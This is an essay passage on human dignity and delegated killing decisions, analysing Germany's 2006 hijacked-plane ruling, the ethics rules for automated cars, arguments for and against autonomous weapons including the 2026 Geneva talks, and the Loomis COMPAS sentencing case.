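The Federal Constitutional Court found two faults in the clause in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006, 1 BvR 357/05). The constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons against a disaster at home. The clause also violated the right to life, read together with human dignity, of everyone aboard except the attackers. Dignity was essential to this second finding because the Basic Law allows parliament to limit the right to life by statute. Police laws, for example, can authorise an officer to shoot a hostage-taker. But no statute may limit dignity, so the judges had to decide whether shooting down the plane would violate it.

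### The object formula

The judges used the object formula, which the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig put into its classic form in the 1950s and which is close to Kant's formula of humanity. The legal scholar Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, quotes the usual wording, which forbids degrading a person to an object, a mere means or a *vertretbare Größe*, a replaceable quantity. German lawyers also use *vertretbar* for goods such as grain, where one sack can replace another.

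Taken literally, the formula would forbid taxation and imprisonment, since both force people to submit to the state. The court narrowed it in a 1970 ruling on wiretapping and applied the narrower test in 2006. Under that test, the state violates dignity when its treatment of someone calls into question their status as a subject with a will and rights of their own.

The judges thought that a state that shot down the plane would treat the passengers as objects, as the hijackers already do. The passengers cannot leave or influence what happens to them, and the state would kill them "as a means to save others" and decide on its own whether they live.

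Some supporters of the statute argued that anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk of being shot down. The judges dismissed this argument as "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others argued that the passengers had become part of the weapon, but the judges thought this described people as things.

The most important counterargument was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The judges answered that the constitution protects every life equally, however long it will last. Otherwise, a patient with a week to live would have a weaker claim against being killed than a healthy person. They added that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed. An association of airline pilots had told them that interceptor pilots can learn little about what is happening on board, even in good weather, and a cabin crew organisation had said that the situation could change within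 seconds.

The judges treated a plane carrying only attackers differently. Attackers choose to attack and can stop at any time by turning away or landing. By making them bear the consequences of that choice, the state treats them as responsible people rather than as objects. The judges also placed the risk of mistaken suspicion on those flying the plane, because a wrongly suspected pilot can obey the interceptors. They still struck down the whole clause because the federal government lacked the power to pass it.

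### Counting the lives

Suppose hijackers are flying 100 innocent people towards a tower where 1,000 others will die on impact. Not counting the hijackers, 1,100 people die if the air force does not shoot, and 100 die if it shoots the plane down over open country. Under the welfare framing, the case for shooting is overwhelming.

Doubt about the facts changes this only in some cases. If there is a chance *p* that the plane will never hit the tower, holding fire leads to 1,100 × (1 − *p*) deaths on average, while shooting leads to 100. Shooting therefore leads to fewer deaths unless *p* is above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. If 300 people are aboard and only 20 remain in an evacuated district, the threshold falls to 20/320, so holding fire leads to fewer deaths on average when *p* is above about 6%. Uncertainty could thus justify restraint when the district is almost empty, but it cannot explain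 a ban that also applies when the tower is full.

Consent is harder to apply. Neither the 100 passengers nor the 1,000 people in the tower agreed to die. Someone who knew only that she would be one of the 1,100 would presumably choose to have the plane shot down, which gives her a 10 in 11 chance of survival instead of none. But no passenger has actually made that choice. If every passenger radioed a request to shoot, part of the complaint would disappear, because the state would no longer be deciding about them on its own, but it would return if even one passenger refused.

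Neither counting lives nor appealing to hypothetical consent therefore removes the court's limit. Someone could state the limit without the word "dignity", as a right of innocent people not to be killed for the benefit of others. In German law, though, a statute could make exceptions to that right if the right were not based on dignity.

### The people on the ground

The most common objection is that the people on the ground have dignity too. The Basic Law requires the state to both respect and protect dignity. The judges accepted that the state must protect people on the ground, but said that it has wide discretion over how and may use only constitutional means. In effect, the duty not to violate dignity comes before the duty to protect it. The German ruling on the kidnapper whom police threatened follows the same order, even though the missing boy also had dignity.

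Von Ungern-Sternberg objects that letting events run their course is also a decision that harms somebody. Societies don't usually accept misfortune as fate, and much of politics and technology exists to prevent it. She also suspects that the number of people at risk influenced the judges, because police may still shoot a hostage-taker even when the shot endangers bystanders. The judges would answer that the hostage-taker is responsible for the danger, which explains why police may shoot him but not why they may endanger the bystanders.

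The ruling also applies only outside war. In war, commanders may launch some attacks that they expect to kill civilians, and the law requires them to consider how many. If dignity is absolute, it is hard to see why innocent people should have less protection in war. Lawyers have since used similar dignity arguments against autonomous weapons.

The word "means" also fits the passengers poorly. In Kant's example, a man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it needs the lender, because without her there is no loan. The air force does not need the passengers, since shooting down an empty plane would protect the tower just as well. Their deaths are foreseen but contribute nothing to the rescue. The judges have a stronger argument when they say that the state disposes of people who had no part in the attack and whom it has a duty to protect.

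### A driver's reflex and a programmer's rule

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, had fourteen members, including lawyers, engineers, car executives and a Catholic bishop. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former constitutional judge. The commission's rules require cars to damage property or injure animals if this prevents injury to people. When an accident is unavoidable, the rules strictly prohibit any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, though they allow general programming to reduce the number of injuries. Under the rules, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who take no part in it.

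The commission gives the example of a driver on a mountain road who finds children playing in front of him and can avoid them only by driving over the cliff. He has a second to decide and his own life is at stake, so a court can later take his fear and haste into account. German criminal law separates unlawful acts from blameworthy ones, so a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may escape punishment. A programmer decides the same question months earlier, for every car that will run the software, so she cannot plead panic.

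Lawyers have argued about this kind of excuse since 1951, when Hans Welzel imagined a railwayman who diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a full passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workmen. Welzel thought the law should excuse him. Von Ungern-Sternberg notes that Welzel was really defending doctors who had taken part in the Nazi killing of patients and claimed they had selected some to save others. German lawyers have largely accepted that such an excuse can exist. But the prevailing view is probably that it applies only when those who die and those who survive were in the same danger, which was not true of the workmen and the passengers.

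A program that chooses crash victims is more like the 2005 statute than like the railwayman's decision. The constitutional judges left open how criminal law should treat a minister who ordered a plane shot down without legal authority. They objected to a law that declared the killing permissible in advance, and such a program would do the same in practice.

The ban on using personal features, such as age, to decide whom to save is the easiest rule to defend on grounds of dignity. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most participants preferred to save children over older people. Von Ungern-Sternberg rejects this as a rule for cars because the law protects young and old lives equally, just as an 18-year-old and an 88-year-old each have one vote.

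The ban is harder to apply, since age affects how badly a crash injures people. According to figures she cites, a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die in a collision as a 20-year-old. A program that ignored age would underestimate the danger to older people, while one that used it would steer towards the young more often. She accepts using age to predict injuries but not to rank lives, although the two could look the same to the person the car hits.

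Parliament adopted part of the commission's scheme in 2021. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), requires an autonomous vehicle to have a system that aims to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh them by personal features, but the provision does not settle whether four lives outweigh one. The explanatory notes cite Article 1 of the Basic Law and state that nobody could regulate every dilemma in advance.

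Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that German law already permits robotaxis in principle. A 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service covers approval and liability, including the roles of the keeper and the "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely. Questions of approval and liability arise whenever such a car goes on the road, whereas a forced choice between lives should be rare.

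### Whether the commission agrees with the court

Suppose a car will kill four people crossing the road unless it swerves onto the pavement and kills one. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks the car may be programmed to swerve. The commission says that programming cars to minimise deaths could be compatible with dignity if it reduces every road user's risk equally, because before anyone knew who the victims would be, the programming was in their interest too. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but makes everyone safer.

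The comparison is weak at the moment of the crash. A doctor who gives an injection does not know whether this patient will be one of the few it harms, and the injection also protects the patient. When the car swerves, its sensors have already located the man on the pavement, and swerving only harms him.

The condition of equal risk is also hard to meet. Imagine a city of a million people with 100 such dilemmas a year. If the cars always stay on course, they kill 400 people a year, and if they always swerve onto the pavement, they kill 100. If every resident is as likely as any other to be in the road or on the pavement, swerving cuts each person's yearly risk from 400 in a million to 100 in a million. But suppose 100,000 frail residents keep to the pavement and never cross in front of these cars. If they make up half of the victims on the pavement, swerving kills 50 of them a year, which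 raises their yearly risk from zero to 1 in 2,000.

A bigger problem is that this reasoning, if it justifies the swerve, also seems to justify the Aviation Security Act. When parliament passed the act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane either, and shooting such planes down might have made almost everyone safer. The man on the pavement even has a stronger complaint than the passengers, because he would have lived if the car had not swerved.

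Von Ungern-Sternberg replies that the statute authorised direct killing, while a rule for cars distributes the risks of traffic, much as other rules distribute donor organs. This argument is convincing for rules about speed, braking and distance, but not for a rule that sends a car towards someone who was safe.

The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the choice affects only how many survive. Its position is consistent with the court's if general programming may lower everyone's risk but may not direct a car at a safe bystander. If programming for the fewest deaths includes swerving into that bystander, the commission has accepted the kind of reasoning that the court rejected.

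The commission was also uneasy about replacing the driver. It worried that a program would decide about a person's death on his behalf, and it called compulsory automation questionable if it degrades people to "a mere network element", which echoes the object formula. But a train passenger also leaves his survival to someone else, and a law that made everyone hire a chauffeur would restrict people just as much. Concern for autonomy therefore explains most of this worry, but it does not explain the ban on ranking victims by age. That ban holds even though sparing the young would save more years of life and most people in the online experiment preferred it. The ban would apply equally to a human official who wrote instructions for human drivers.

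## Autonomous weapons and the claim that machines must not decide who dies

Some autonomous weapons are built to attack people, whereas a driverless car is built to avoid hitting them and has to choose between victims only when something has already gone wrong. The South African lawyer Christof Heyns thought this difference mattered. In 2013, as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, he urged states to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed how to deal with them. He set out the dignity case against these weapons at length in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017).

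An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. People design the weapon and decide whether and where to release it, but they do not choose the particular person or vehicle it strikes, or when. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control is therefore not autonomous. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, uses a narrower definition that covers only weapons that find and fire on targets "without meaningful human control".

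Some autonomous weapons have been in service for decades. According to Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, more than 30 countries had weapons like the Phalanx, a crew-supervised gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship. South Korea had a sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, with a mode that let it select and engage targets itself. Israel's Harpy drone circles an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The war in Ukraine has since produced smaller and cheaper systems. By 2025 both sides were flying drones whose pilot picks a target on a screen and whose software steers the last few hundred metres, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself.

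The dignity argument concerns weapons that select which people to attack. It does not cover attacks in which a pilot picks the target, and few would say that shooting down a missile offends anyone's dignity.

### The argument and its versions

Much of the opposition to these weapons rests on doubts about their competence. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian deaths that are excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. If a weapon cannot do this, it is unlawful already and nobody needs to mention dignity. Heyns therefore separates the question whether machines *can* target properly from the question whether they *should* hold the power of life and death even if they can. His answer to the latter is no, and the reasoning runs roughly like this:

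- Every human being has dignity, including an enemy soldier whom the law allows others to kill.
- Whoever decides to kill a person must recognise that this is a person, and give that fact weight.
- When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks someone, the weapon makes the decision.
- An autonomous weapon cannot recognise anyone as a person.
- So killing someone with an autonomous weapon violates that person's dignity, even if the attack is lawful and harms no more bystanders than a human's would.

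Writers who accept this conclusion disagree about what the machine lacks. Heyns relies partly on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in 2012 that the laws of war presuppose human judgement. To decide whether a civilian has made himself a lawful target, for example, a soldier must judge whether his actions are harmful enough, whether they cause the harm directly, and whether he means them to help one side. Asaro thinks such guidelines need interpretation, unlike the rules of chess, and that nobody may delegate the decision to kill to an unsupervised machine. Heyns concludes that a killing nobody has deliberated about is arbitrary, and so violates the victim's right to life as well as his dignity.

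Heyns adds that such a weapon reduces its targets to the "0's and 1's" of computer code and makes each death indistinguishable from the others. The victims cannot appeal to their enemy's humanity, or even hope that it will play a part. He also thinks people on the side using the weapon lose some of their dignity, because dignity includes making moral choices and answering for them, and the machine kills in their name without any of them having made the choice.

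The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow emphasizes the relationship between attacker and target. He follows Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that force on the battlefield can be justified only as something one person does to another. On this view, a soldier who fires at an enemy has a relationship with him, however hostile, and acknowledges the facts that make him a combatant. In a draft of his 2016 paper, Sparrow compared killing by machine to the way people treat vermin.

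Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. They imagine a sociopath who would follow every rule of war but could not care why the rules exist. They think most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and that we should feel the same about a weapon that cannot care either. They count this as a reason against such weapons, but one that stronger reasons could outweigh, so unlike Heyns they do not conclude that the weapons are always wrong.

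### Shells, mines and missiles

Saxton asks whether soldiers killed by machine guns in the trenches of the First World War died with substantially more dignity than soldiers killed by autonomous guns would. He thinks war takes away people's dignity in any case, because commanders deliberately sacrifice lives for military objectives. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, made a similar objection in 2018 on the humanitarian law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Pop argued that if dignity rests on people's capacity to govern themselves, then killing them against their will always violates it, as much with a rifle or cruise missile as with an autonomous weapon.

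Heyns partly answers this objection by asking for human deliberation somewhere in the chain that leads to an attack, not necessarily at every shot. Most artillery and cruise missiles pass his test, because the officer who orders the bombardment of a trench can consider the men in it. A buried landmine fails, because the soldier who laid it may be far away, or dead, when somebody steps on it. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because mines keep killing civilians after a war is over. A defender of the dignity argument can accept that mines wrong soldiers too. The argument then applies to any weapon that kills people whom nobody had in mind, which makes it more consistent but means that the wrong has little to do with the machine's intelligence.

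Pop also considers the status account of dignity, on which it might be an insult to be killed by something that ranks below a human being. She finds this implausible, because viruses and wild animals would then violate their victims' dignity. That objection seems weak, since a weapon, unlike a wild animal, is sent by someone. Status has long affected how people are put to death. For centuries European courts had nobles beheaded and commoners hanged. In 1791 the French legislature extended beheading to everyone condemned to death, an example of Waldron's levelling up. The French then built the guillotine to carry out these executions and regarded it as an improvement. The machine helped give people of every rank the same death, though a human court had first considered each prisoner's case. The status account therefore gives little support to the idea that a machine's involvement is degrading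 in itself. It fits better with Heyns's complaint that nobody has considered the person.

### Soldiers who kill with hatred

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch has written that whoever takes a life must truly understand its value and the significance of its loss. The philosopher Maciej Zając replies, in *No Right To Mercy* (2020), that only a tiny fraction of soldiers in history can have met this standard, including those who fought justly for a good cause. People join armies for adventure, pay, comradeship or family tradition, and many kill in fear or anger. An army could not enforce the standard either, because nobody can inspect soldiers' thoughts. Zając argues that an enemy has a right to certain treatment but no right to be thought of in a certain way.

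Zając applies the same reasoning to the sociopath. If a sniper shoots a war criminal who is about to hurt a civilian, the civilian is safe and the criminal is dead whether the sniper fired from cruelty or from pity. The sniper's motive affects how much credit he deserves and what we learn about his character, but we would want him to fire either way. Zając suspects that the imagined sociopath worries us because we doubt that he would keep following the rules.

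A defender can say that the hateful soldier at least fails to meet a demand that applies to him. Others can blame him for it, and he may regret it years later, while nobody can sensibly make that demand of a drone. This is a real difference between the soldier and the drone, but it matters little to the person killed. If killing with contempt violates dignity and killing without any attitude violates it too, then an army that replaces hateful soldiers with machines still violates dignity, only in a different way. Zając points out that machines do not rape and are unlikely to torture or deliberately humiliate anyone. Heyns himself calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low". So this version of the argument supports using attentive, restrained soldiers rather than machines, but it does not obviously support using the soldiers that armies actually have.

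### Whether a soldier has a right to mercy

Heyns describes two barriers that protect a soldier. The attack must be lawful, and a human must also think it necessary in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second barrier. His example of that barrier is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

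Zając thinks the only argument against these weapons that is really about dignity is the one from mercy, in the narrow sense of sparing someone one may lawfully kill. He still finds it weak, because the risks of mercy usually fall on other people. When the Confederate army was escaping from Richmond in 1865, the Union general Ulysses Grant did not have the heart to turn his artillery on the fleeing men, and he expected to capture them soon anyway. Over the next week those men fought his soldiers in some of the most desperate fighting of the war, and he worried that they would get away and become guerrillas. A general has the legal authority to impose such risks on his troops, but a private who lets an armed enemy go has no such authority over his comrades.

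Zając makes an exception for children and others whom armies force to fight. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, described a mission in which the Taliban used a six-year-old as a spotter. His team refused to consider killing the child, although a much larger force might have attacked them as a result. Zając concedes that a weapon with ordinary instructions might have fired, but he thinks armies could give weapons stricter instructions wherever children may be fighting. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait, retreat or try to capture someone when a frightened soldier would shoot.

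Suppose soldiers may lawfully fire in 10,000 encounters but hold fire out of pity in 1% of them, sparing 100 people. If robots that can risk waiting take prisoners in 3% of the same encounters, they spare 300. Heyns fears that commercial and military pressure will push manufacturers to set weapons to use all the force the law allows, in which case the weapons would spare nobody. The number of people spared depends on how armies program the weapons, and the welfare framing already covers that number. Dignity could add a distinction between being spared by a person and being spared by a rule.

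That difference is hard to turn into a right, because mercy is by definition more than a person is owed. The closest legal model is in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives everyone sentenced to death a right to *seek* a pardon, though no right to receive one. A soldier might likewise have a claim to face an enemy capable of sparing him, but a soldier who is asleep when a bomb lands on his barracks has no chance to ask. Heyns admits that many targets have no real opportunity to appeal to anyone, and says that autonomous weapons would take away the hope of doing so. Losing that hope is bad for people who live under threat, but the welfare framing also counts that harm.

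### The commander who sends the weapon

The claim that the weapon makes the decision is also open to doubt. Saxton points out that even a sentry gun in fully autonomous mode needs a commander who decides to deploy it. If the commander makes the decision, then a person who can recognise others as persons has made the choice, and any failure of respect is hers.

Heyns replies that whoever programs or activates such a weapon decides too early and too generally, because they cannot know the circumstances in which it will fire. He compares this with mandatory death sentences, which human rights bodies condemn because a legislature has decided in advance that everyone in some category must die, and no judge can consider the individual case. He also reads the 2006 German judgment on hijacked aircraft as a ruling against authorising deaths in a hypothetical case. An advantage of this version of the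 argument is that people commit the wrong, not software, so nobody has to explain how a program can insult anyone.

The comparison with the death penalty breaks down at an important point, though. A prisoner's history might persuade a judge to spare him, but the laws of war, as Heyns himself notes, let a commander attack soldiers simply because they belong to the enemy's forces. The law permits attacks on reluctant conscripts and volunteers alike. It does matter legally whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and whether civilians are nearby. A decision made in advance ignores these facts only if the weapon fails to detect them, which is a question of the weapon's competence.

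Heyns does not object to every weapon that finds its own target. He imagines one that enters a building, identifies a particular enemy commander and kills only him, sparing the civilians whom a bomb would have killed. He thinks human control could be adequate here, because a person chose the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after its release. He also thinks people might keep enough control by programming a weapon and having the power to override it, as long as events do not move too fast for them to use it. Otherwise human approval is only a formality, which is also a problem when software makes decisions in offices. So for Heyns, control depends on how far in advance someone decides, how wide an area the decision covers and how specific it is. The claim that "machines must not decide who dies" suggests a sharper line than his examples support.

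### If the machines kill fewer civilians

Heyns accepts that autonomous weapons may one day target much better than people do, and that many more people would then die under a ban. He would still ban those without meaningful human control. He argues that human rights law forbids torture even when it would save lives, and limits mass surveillance even when it would expose terrorist plots. In his view, the right to life protects a dignified life, not just biological survival.

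Torture is not a close parallel, because banning it spares the prisoner, whereas a human may still kill the enemy soldier if autonomous weapons are banned. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks human crews kill 300 civilians and autonomous weapons would kill 200, and that both kill the same number of soldiers. Under a ban, 100 more civilians would die so that a person, rather than a machine, decides to kill the soldiers. The German judgment does not support that exchange either, because it protected innocent passengers, whereas here the state kills the same soldiers whichever weapon it uses.

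Zając goes further and argues that respect for human worth gives us a reason to develop the weapons. He hopes they will spare civilians and eventually take human soldiers off the front line. Heyns doubts this, partly because he thinks that if machines do the killing, over decades fewer people will carry the memory of it home and fewer will work to prevent the next war. Easier wars could kill far more people than accurate weapons save. That is a strong objection, but it concerns people's welfare and doesn't depend on the idea of dignity.

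### A machine that behaves like a good soldier

Zając thinks a weapon would give enemy soldiers all the respect they are owed if it accepted surrenders, left the wounded alone and held its fire when it could not tell fighters from civilians. Sparrow's comparison to killing vermin fails for any weapon that obeys the laws of war, because nobody offers vermin the chance to surrender or treats their injuries. The understanding of human worth that Docherty looks for is needed in the people who write the rules, not in the weapon that follows them.

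Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that an autonomous weapon respects no one because it only carries out the list of rules its programmers gave it. This describes the software of 2015 better than today's systems, which learn from data and respond to situations that nobody listed. But a trained system may be no more able to care about the person it aims at than a rule-following program is. A defender of their argument could reply that imitating the results of deliberation is not recognition respect.

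How much this matters probably depends on the relationship. A bereaved person wants a friend's attention, but most soldiers don't want that from an enemy gunner several kilometres away. As Zając says, the relation between persons that Sparrow describes is missing from almost all modern combat. Sparrow could reply that killing someone creates a relation, because it is the gravest thing one person can do to another. But on that view, bomber crews and distant gunners have failed to meet the demands of that relation for a century.

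### One strike with a pilot and one without

Two versions of the same attack can isolate the difference between a human and a machine deciding to kill. A commander orders attacks on any military truck using an enemy supply road between midnight and 4 a.m., as long as no more than two civilians are likely to die. In one version, a drone pilot sees a truck with three soldiers stop beside a farmhouse, judges the attack lawful and fires. In the other, the drone's software detects the same truck, makes the same assessment and fires the same missile. Both attacks kill the three soldiers and a couple asleep in the farmhouse. In both versions, the commander is responsible, investigators have the same recordings, and none of the five people killed had agreed to anything.

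The matched comparison must also account for pilots holding back. If pilots call off one attack in fifty because they are moved by something on the screen, their attacks will kill fewer people over a year than the software's. So suppose the software also calls off one in fifty, in the same kinds of scene. The remaining difference is that the pilot looked at this truck and this house and decided to fire, while the commander who used the software had thought only about trucks and civilians in general.

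The obvious alternatives to dignity don't explain an objection to the software's attack. The commander is accountable in both versions, and both attacks come under the same law and the same government. Heyns suggests that perhaps only those who put themselves at risk may kill, but the pilot may be on another continent and runs no more risk than the software does. Something still seems wrong, more so for the couple than for the soldiers, because nobody weighed the couple's deaths except as part of a limit of two. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes the easy problem of choosing the munition that does least damage near a school from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack near a school at all. In the software's version, the commander settled the hard problem hours earlier, without knowing about the farmhouse.

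The objection also applies to some killing by humans, however. During the Vietnam War, American gunners shelled roads and crossings at night because the enemy might be there, with nobody watching where the shells fell. Humans fired every round, but no one considered the people below. If the couple in the farmhouse have a complaint, so did anyone living near those crossings. The wrong would then be killing people without considering them, which autonomous weapons would make easier to do on a large scale.

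How much weight the objection deserves is a separate question. Suppose the drone's sensors detect two sleeping people whom the pilot would miss on his screen, so the software waits until the truck has driven on. The couple live, and the soldiers die a kilometre further down the road. Anyone who still insists that the pilot decide would have to tell the couple that having a person consider their deaths mattered more than their lives.

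### How much weight dignity can carry

Birnbacher applied his account of dignity as a core of basic rights to autonomous weapons in 2016. He thinks that using them does not in itself humiliate anyone, and that soldiers accept the risk of death as part of their role. In his view, the dignity at stake is that of civilians, who cannot leave. He argues that weapons that are unpredictable, that only one side has and that may not tell a farmer from a fighter could cause so much dread that living under them resembles torture. He adds that drones and remote-controlled missiles can do the same. Zając points out that the law protects soldiers too, for example from treacherous attacks and needless suffering. Neither finds a wrong unique to autonomous weapons.

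Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban, comes to a similar conclusion in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). She finds that the weapons offend dignity on several accounts. They threaten at least four entries on Nussbaum's list, though other weapons do too: a life of normal length, bodily integrity, emotions free of blighting fear, and control over one's surroundings. Sharkey also thinks that the appeal to dignity is useful for rallying support but unclear in meaning. In 2018 the president of KAIST, a South Korean university facing a boycott over a weapons laboratory, promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity". Sharkey notes that this might rule out all military research, or only research that takes control away from people. She concludes that dignity is one of many reasons for a ban and "not the most compelling".

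Sharkey's strongest objection is that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants or understand what people are doing. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in 2019 that an objection to machines' competence may expire as machines improve, and that only dignity could support a general ban. They are right that Sharkey's objection depends on the state of the technology, which has changed a great deal since she wrote. But the permanence of the dignity argument is useful only if the argument is sound. If the wrong that remains after the matched comparison is one that artillery shares, it may justify rules on how people use many weapons, but it is a weak basis for banning one of them.

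Pop advises people to avoid the word "dignity" in this debate until they agree on what it means. That seems too strict, since diplomats also argue about "humanity" and "proportionality" without agreed definitions. She makes a better point when she says that people who invoke dignity should explain how the weapon violates it.

### The campaigners, the Red Cross and the pope

Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, as Sharkey describes it, argued that autonomous weapons could not obey the laws of war, would remove compassion as a check on killing, would make it easier to start wars and would leave nobody accountable for unlawful deaths. Docherty added the dignity argument in a 2014 report, writing that an inanimate machine could not comprehend the significance of a lost life. In 2018 the organisation relied on the Martens clause, an old provision in the laws of war that protects people under "the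 principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. The clause is probably the most direct legal route for this kind of argument, because a lawyer can use it without first defining dignity.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people comes closest to the dignity argument, but that argument would also apply to weapons that attack only tanks, since they kill the crews without anyone considering them. The ban makes more sense as a practical rule, because software can recognise a tank more easily than it can tell a fighter from a hunter with a gun.

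In 2026 the ICRC's public language was mostly about control. That August it joined the UN in calling for urgent rules, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) carried the warning "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Days later the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain. On 24 November its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control", in the words of the title of Spoljaric's *ICRC president* (2026). A moral red line implies a matter of principle, but people can want human control for safety, legality or accountability as well as dignity.

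Pope Leo XIV states the principle most directly in paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, a passage the US bishops' conference quotes in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). Leo writes that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person", so nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. This is close to Heyns's argument and to Sparrow's idea of a relation between persons. Leo's argument places the fault with whoever hands over the decision, so it does not depend on the machine taking away the victim's dignity, which is impossible according to Catholic teaching.

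Leo also writes that any technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold of conflict. That description covers bombers, long-range guns and drones with human pilots. He seems to accept this, since he says that AI does not remove the inhumanity of war and can only make it faster and more impersonal. Someone who thinks that war itself offends dignity can consistently say the same of older weapons, but that position is harder to hold for a government that intends to keep its artillery.

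### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They created a group of governmental experts in 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group's latest mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or only a political commitment. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised during the talks.

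Human control is the most important concept in those talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes debates that September over how to characterise the weapons and over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". At that session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says that before the March 2026 session, some participants complained that the text had lost earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit both unpredictable systems and those that don't allow meaningful human control.

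A government can support each of these requirements without believing that killing by machine violates human dignity. Predictability protects civilians, traceability helps investigators find out who was responsible, and a reliable weapon hits what its user intended. Human control can serve all three purposes, and it can also serve dignity if a person must attend to the particular attack. But "context-appropriate" control might mean either that a commander limits a weapon to one road for four hours or that a person must look at every target. Whether it satisfies Heyns's argument depends on which of these states have in mind.

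The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair (UN, 2026), and passed it to the convention's review conference, which opened on 16 November. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 member states can block the others. The United States and Russia both opposed the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers the weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

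Instead, the delegates gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his government called this a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots thought it delayed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and repeated its call for binding rules. The dispute was over whether new law is needed and whether it should be binding, and neither the American nor the Russian objection, as Jurist reports them, answered the dignity argument. A government could accept everything Heyns wrote about the dead soldier and still prefer a voluntary code.

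## Courts: whether a defendant is owed a human judge

The law lets a commander attack enemy soldiers without considering each one, but before a state imprisons a defendant, it must give her a hearing in which someone considers her particular case. If software wrongs people by failing to consider them, the wrong should be easiest to see in court. Judges already use software, and some defendants have objected.

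### A risk score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a program that compares an offender's record and interview answers with data on other offenders and rates his risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

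Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy. The program also took his sex into account. He said that he had not received an individual sentence because the program works from group data. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It noted that Loomis could at least correct the facts behind the score, since the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, and it thought a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women.

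Loomis's complaint about group data comes closest to an argument from dignity. His expert compared COMPAS to how insurers sort drivers into risk groups. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision could score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. The justices agreed that a sentence based mainly on such a score would raise a due process problem. They therefore barred judges from using scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for every sentence. They upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had said it would have been "exactly the same" without the score.

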